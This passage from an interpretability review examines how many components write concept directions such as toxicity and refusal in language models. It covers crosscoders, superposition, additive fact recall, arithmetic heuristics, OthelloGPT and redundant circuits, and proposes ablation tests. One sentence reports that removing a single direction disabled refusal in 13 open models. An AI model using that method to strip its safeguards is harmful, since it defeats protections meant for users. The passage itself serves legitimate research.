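The direction lengths in a crosscoder can also be misleading. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight positions in the residual stream, covering the middle layers of four models, and compared two measures of how widely a feature is spread. One uses the lengths of the feature's directions. The other sets the input from one layer to zero and records the relative change in the feature's activation, $S^l$. In both cases they divide the sum over layers by the largest value:

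$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_l S^l}{\max_l S^l}$$

If removing one layer changes a feature's activation by 80%, removing another changes it by 40%, and removing any of the rest changes nothing, the feature's coherence is 1.5. A feature that depends equally on all eight layers has a coherence of 8. Average coherence was above 7 when measured by direction length, but about 2 when measured by dependence on the inputs, so a typical feature was in effect driven by one or two layers.

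The cause is the training objective, which scores each layer's reconstruction separately and does not penalize a feature for relying on a single layer's input. The team derived each feature's weights in all layers from a small set of shared factors, and hid each layer's input at random 5% of the time so that a feature relying on one layer would sometimes fail. In Pythia-410M, the two changes together doubled the coherence, while the shared factors alone left it near 2.

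Features with high coherence tended to represent meanings, such as US states or verbs of advocacy, while those with low coherence tended to represent digits or punctuation. A language model judged 405 features meaningful in Gemma-2-2B with a standard crosscoder and 3,319 with the modified one. But reading from several layers didn't account for all the improvement. In Pythia-410M, the average score for classifying texts with single features across six tasks was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder, 68.1 for the version with both changes, and 74.3 for the version without hidden layers, whose coherence hadn't risen. Each result comes from one training run.

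The residual stream at any layer contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a crosscoder can read a feature from one position even if ten layers wrote it. In the 20-layer AND network, the stream after the last layer would be enough to read every feature. The crosscoder results therefore don't show that only one or two layers write each feature. Likewise, high coherence may mean only that a finished feature persists and the crosscoder reads several copies of it. Training a crosscoder on the separate outputs of the MLP blocks would test this more directly, but Demou and colleagues list that setting as untested.

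### What dictionaries leave out

If several layers write a feature jointly, an autoencoder trained on a layer partway through may receive only part of the feature and fail to represent it, leaving that part in the reconstruction error. One experiment on Gemma-2-2B looked for this in phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". At the last word, the circuit depended heavily on error terms in the middle layers, up to about layer 18, where a feature for plural subjects appeared.

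Replacing nearly all the error terms at that word with their averages lowered the circuit's faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone didn't help. Restoring 25 features in layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to about 0.8. Restoring just the three most important features from layers 16 to 21 returned faithfulness to its original level.

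This would be expected if the errors held unfinished versions of the features in layers 18 and 19. It would also be expected if they held ordinary, complete features that the autoencoders had missed, as long as their influence passed through the restored features. An attempt to distinguish these explanations with a crosscoder failed because too many of its features never became active. The errors therefore matter to these later features, but it is still unclear whether several layers wrote their contents jointly.

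### What superposition predicts for a concept direction

If superposition explains a long table of neurons, each contributor should write many unrelated directions. In the AND example, a neuron serves 4,950 pairs. If the layer writes each pair with equal strength along its own roughly perpendicular direction, the neuron's write vector has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4950} \approx 0.014$ with each of them. That is less than the 0.02 that a random vector typically has in a stream of 2,304 dimensions. In general, a neuron's alignment with a feature falls below chance level once the neuron serves more features than the stream has dimensions. Choosing neurons by their cosine with a probe, as the toxicity studies did, would then miss the main writers. In the 50-neuron network, where each neuron serves about 11 functions, the same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.3, which would be easy to spot.

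In GPT-2 small, some neurons align with the sentiment direction much more closely than expected by chance, so they probably serve few features. For toxicity, most write vectors had no consistent alignment across three related directions. Heavy sharing would produce this result, but so would neurons with no role in toxicity. Testing for sharing more directly would require finding out what else the largest contributors to a probed direction write, then checking whether ablating them damages those unrelated features by a similar proportion. The sentiment and toxicity studies didn't do this. The toxicity study measured the edited model's fluency, which is too coarse to show which other features were damaged.

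Superposition also predicts that the number of contributors falls when a good dictionary replaces the neurons. If 20 neurons encode one feature, their 20 entries in the table should become one. If a concept consists of 50 specialised features, each encoded by 20 neurons, the table averaged over prompts may contain up to 1,000 neurons, which the dictionary should reduce to 50 features. The transcoder graphs of probe scores had a few hundred features per concept, but the study didn't count the neurons behind the same scores, so the two numbers can't be compared.

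Comparisons on next-token tasks give conflicting results. Shi and colleagues cite a study of verb agreement in Pythia-70M, in which about 100 dictionary features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with a better method in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between neurons and features disappeared. Needing fewer features than neurons is also weak evidence by itself, because Shi and colleagues report that on several standard evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones. A fair test would score the same concept direction on the same prompts in both neurons and features, then repeat this for a random direction. The number of units needed should fall much further from neurons to features for the concept direction than for the random one.

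The third prediction is that, on texts that lack a concept, the projection on its direction should drift as more concepts that share its neurons become active. In the AND example, the readout for the pair A and D is 0 when only A is active, 0.1 when A and B are, and 0.2 when A, B and C are. This interference among neurons depends on how much two concepts' lists of contributors overlap. Overlapping directions also cause interference in the stream, but that interference depends on the cosine between the two directions and would occur even if each concept had a single writer.

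Marks and Tegmark considered how overlapping directions affect probes for truth. None of the studies of toxicity, sentiment, refusal or emotion compared the contributor lists of two concepts and then measured what happens when both concepts are present. Such an experiment would need only two probed directions with known contributors, and prompts that contain each concept alone, both, or neither. The most informative pairs would have nearly perpendicular directions but many contributors in common, because the overlap between their directions in the residual stream would predict almost no interference.

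## Computation that really is divided among many components

Under the superposition explanation, a concept direction has many writers because one code is spread over shared neurons. A direction can also have many writers because the components do different jobs. Each may add partial evidence, so that only the sum tracks the concept. Later layers may amplify what earlier layers wrote. The network may also contain several sets of components that can each produce the result.

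Most of the direct evidence comes from tasks where the target is the next token, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. These tasks are useful comparisons because an output score is also a projection of the residual stream, but they don't show how a network writes to a toxicity or sentiment direction.

### Adding up partial evidence

Suppose a network has to recognise numbers divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The score is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 5, so its sign is always right even though no single component detects divisibility by 6. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use this example in *Summing Up The Facts* to explain what they call additive computation.

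A researcher could score the two circuits by class contrast, as for a concept direction. Among numbers not divisible by 6, 40% are even and 20% are divisible by 3. The even-number circuit therefore contributes 0.6 to the gap between the classes, and the divisible-by-3 circuit contributes 0.8. Both scores are correct, but neither circuit detects divisibility by 6.

Chughtai and colleagues looked for this pattern in Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each attention head's direct contribution to the answer into the part that came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part that came from the relation ("is in the country of"). They also measured how much each head raised other facts about the subject, such as "Rome", and other possible answers to the question, such as "Spain".

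A subject head is one whose contribution from the subject tokens is, on average, more than ten times its contribution from the relation tokens. Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads, defined by the opposite ratio, promote many countries at once and hardly favour the right one. Mixed heads do both. The MLP blocks at the last token also promote many possible answers, but they promote the right one less than the others. The right answer wins because it is the only candidate that gets support from both the subject and the relation.

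The dataset was small and hand-written, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The comparison with concept directions is also imperfect. A head that wrongly promotes "basketball" does little harm as long as another word scores higher, but a concept direction has no rival candidates, so every contributor that misfires shifts the projection.

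### Arithmetic from narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found the same kind of summing among single neurons. They gave four language models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and reported their main results for Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP blocks from about layer 16 onwards write the answer there. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For this prompt, it would slightly raise the scores of the correct answer, 158, and nearby numbers.

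For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 over 16 layers, were enough to keep the arithmetic working. Nikankin and colleagues sorted these neurons by rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the rule. By this test, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule.

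They then set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on prompts that didn't. It didn't fall further partly because other rules apply to the same prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that apply to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

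They call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many memorised rules without a common algorithm. Later studies dispute that there is no common algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and intervening on a group selectively changes its digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the heuristic account with evidence that models add by rotating numbers represented on a helix. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work in which MLP layers estimate the size of an answer and attention layers handle remainders.

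All of these accounts divide the work among many components, so the dispute matters less for counting the contributors than for explaining what they do. The dispute may also be partly about wording. A standard circuit for fast parallel addition consists of simple logical operations on the input bits, and someone who examined its parts one by one would not see an algorithm either.

### Many rules behind a probed direction

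That last point comes from a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the forum LessWrong. The report is a closer comparison because its target is a set of probed directions. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read from its residual stream whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours", and editing the stream along those directions changes which moves the model predicts as legal.

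The report traces one rule in the first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct the board. For many squares, the probe's reading rises and falls across the layers, as it would if the model were adding up many rules that are usually right.

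Another commenter suggests that a transformer might work this way because partial estimates are the best it can do. Tracking the board move by move can take up to 60 steps, and the model has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from an earlier move, because that board isn't ready until the layer where the current one is needed.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how many neurons follow describable rules by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. They then picked a pattern of three squares that makes a move legal and zeroed the neurons that respond to it. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions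 with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

That tenfold ratio depends on the strict cutoff. The average drop in probability was only twice as large with the target pattern as with the other one (0.062 against 0.031). The neurons therefore matter measurably more for their own pattern, but the model has other ways to recognise it. More than half of layer 5 didn't fit a compact rule, and Singh and colleagues note that another study found circuits for flipped pieces that aren't rule-based.

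### Signals that grow over depth

Many components can contribute to a concept direction even when only one detects the concept, because later layers can amplify what that component wrote. Suppose one component writes 1 along a direction, and each of the next 20 layers reads the projection and adds 10% of it. The final projection is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$. Direct attribution assigns 15% of the total to the first component, 1.5% to the first amplifier and 9% to the last. But ablating any one amplifier lowers the final projection by 9%, and ablating the first component reduces it to zero. Direct attribution therefore gives later amplifiers higher scores even though all the amplifiers are equally important, and it understates the importance of the only component that detects the concept.

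Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked how concepts become readable over depth in 35 models, using seven concepts such as credibility, negation and sentiment. At each layer $l$ he measured the distance between the two class averages relative to the spread of the examples:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{-}\right)}}$$

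Here $\Sigma_l^{+}$ and $\Sigma_l^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace sums the variances over all dimensions. The curve often had more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. That average depends on a detector that accepts bumps as small as 0.5% of the maximum. For the concept of event order in Pythia-1.4B, the peaks were at layers 4 and 12 of 24.

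The directions at the two peaks were usually quite different. Across 34 cases with several peaks, the average cosine between the shallow and deep directions was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Lindsey and colleagues saw similar drift in crosscoder features. This drift can distort attribution. If early components write a total of 10 along the shallow direction, scoring them against the deep one credits them with only 1.2 to 4.1.

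Henry can't tell whether a concept has two separate representations or one direction that rotates gradually. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described an abrupt transition between two representations, but the August revision withdrew that claim. None of the paper's seven advance predictions was confirmed. Most of the causal evidence is partly circular, because Henry defines the zones by the distance between class averages and then tests them by deleting the direction that joins those averages. In a test on the models' next-token predictions, ablating at the peak had no more effect than ablating at matched control layers. The paper is reasonable evidence that directions change with depth, but weak evidence that particular layers build a concept.

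### Several circuits for one task

A claim to have found *the* writers of a direction assumes that only one set of components could do the job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption for GPT-2. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for small sets of connections between components that perform the task alone, with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the connections they had found the first time.

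Two of the sets Chen and colleagues found contain 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 connections. Each gives the right name every time, and they share only 96 connections. Twenty searches with the penalty gave sets that averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 connections in common. They conclude that many mechanisms support the task and that the searches don't converge on a common core.

Their own numbers suggest a weaker conclusion. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections, so the observed overlap of 96 is about twice the chance level. Twenty random sets would almost certainly share none, but the twenty observed sets share 11, and those 11 perform the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the second set was still in place. So the two sets are not backups for each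 other. The connections they share may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere once the first set is gone.

The shared core also has limits. Three of the 11 connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, and this chain alone reaches 86.7%. Searches that excluded these three connections failed on the whole task but succeeded when Chen and colleagues handled the two possible orders of the names separately. A core can therefore seem indispensable only because the task combines cases the network could handle in different ways.

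The target is also loose, because a set passes as long as the right name scores higher than the wrong one. With a different search method and a criterion of that kind, the least similar pair of circuits for this task overlapped by 6%. The least similar pair overlapped by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's entire output distribution.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret similar findings differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, where the model sees A B C D and later A B C and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small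 transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected that difference. They conclude that the circuit search picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of a single computation.

Each component's contribution to a concept direction in a given run is a fixed number, so redundancy among components doesn't make the attribution table ambiguous. Redundancy still undermines any claim that a sufficient subset of components is the direction's only source.

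### One label for many cues

"Toxicity" covers insults, threats, slurs and sexual remarks. A network might detect each of these separately and never combine them, but a researcher who labels all of them toxic would still find a toxicity direction.

Suppose four detectors each respond to a different kind of toxic comment by writing 4 along their own perpendicular axis, and the four kinds are equally common in the data. A threat then puts the stream at (0, 4, 0, 0), and a harmless comment leaves it at zero. The average toxic comment is at (1, 1, 1, 1), so the unit difference-in-means direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every toxic comment has a projection of exactly 2 on this direction and every harmless one has 0, so the direction separates them perfectly. The table correctly lists all four detectors as contributors to this projection, but the network never computed it as a variable.

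Steering doesn't expose the problem, because adding 8 units along the direction moves the stream by (4, 4, 4, 4), which switches on all four signals at full strength. The output becomes more toxic even if every later component reads only one axis.

Some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into separate directions for curses, milder insults and sexual terms, and the features that Palit and colleagues found for toxicity and sentiment varied from prompt to prompt. Henry gives a more direct warning. The text pairs for moral valence were supposed to contrast its presence with its absence, but human raters judged none of the ten pairs they saw to be clean. Many pairs contrasted moral with immoral behaviour instead. The procedure still produced a stable direction, because a difference in means exists for any two sets of texts.

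### Whether anything reads the sum

Whether a variable is real doesn't depend on how many components contribute to it. An election total comes from many voters, and it still determines the result. Likewise, if later layers respond to the projection on the toxicity direction in the same way whichever cue supplied it, the network has a toxicity variable, even though many components write to it.

A researcher can test whether later components read only the sum by editing the stream in ways that leave the projection unchanged and seeing whether those components respond differently. In the four-detector example, the points (0, 4, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) all have a projection of 2. A component that reads only the sum responds identically to all three. If there are instead four separate readers that each need at least 3 on their own axis, one responds to the first point and none respond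 to the other two.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that deeper Othello models finish computing the board state in their middle layers and use it to choose moves. A one-layer model also encodes the board linearly, so probes can read it, but the model doesn't use it to choose moves.

The evidence for a shared variable is stronger for refusal than for toxicity. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in 13 open models by removing one direction from each, which would be surprising if each kind of harmful request had its own route to a refusal. However, Henry also cites work that finds refusal occupies a cone with several dimensions, so later layers could read mainly one direction but also others.

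### A test against superposition

Divided work and superposition both produce long lists of contributing neurons. If the work is divided, each neuron or small group contributes under a condition that a researcher can describe, and removing that neuron or group harms the cases that meet the condition. Under superposition, removing neurons should also damage unrelated features.

For toxicity, the test needs comments sorted by kind, such as threats, insults and slurs, each paired with a harmless version. A researcher would rank neurons by their contribution to the toxicity direction on half of the threats, then ablate the top-ranked neurons together on new comments and measure the model's score for "yes" over "no" when asked whether each comment is toxic. Repeating the ablation on unrelated questions, such as a text's sentiment or language, would show any wider damage. Ablating an equally large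 random set of active neurons would give the baseline.

| If the cause is | Threats | Other toxic comments | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for each cue | worse | little change | little change |
| Superposition, one toxicity feature | worse | equally worse | worse |
| Superposition, a feature for each cue | worse | less affected | worse |
| Amplification of one signal | worse | equally worse | little change |
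| Redundant sets | little change until a second set goes | little change | little change |

The researcher should also use half of the comments to describe what each neuron responds to, then check that the description predicts the neuron's activation on the other half. Otherwise, a group of neurons that responds to something the dataset's threats happen to share, such as the second person, could be mistaken for a threat detector. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies a related check to arithmetic. It identifies important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and code, then tests whether the neurons common to all three are sufficient and necessary.

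The scores should be continuous, because the Othello ablation looked either two or ten times as specific depending on the cutoff. The results may also fall between the rows. A threat detector could be a group of neurons that also serve other features, in which case the computation is divided among cues and each cue's detector is in superposition. The pattern in the third row would reveal this, and the table of contributors would then be long for two separate reasons.
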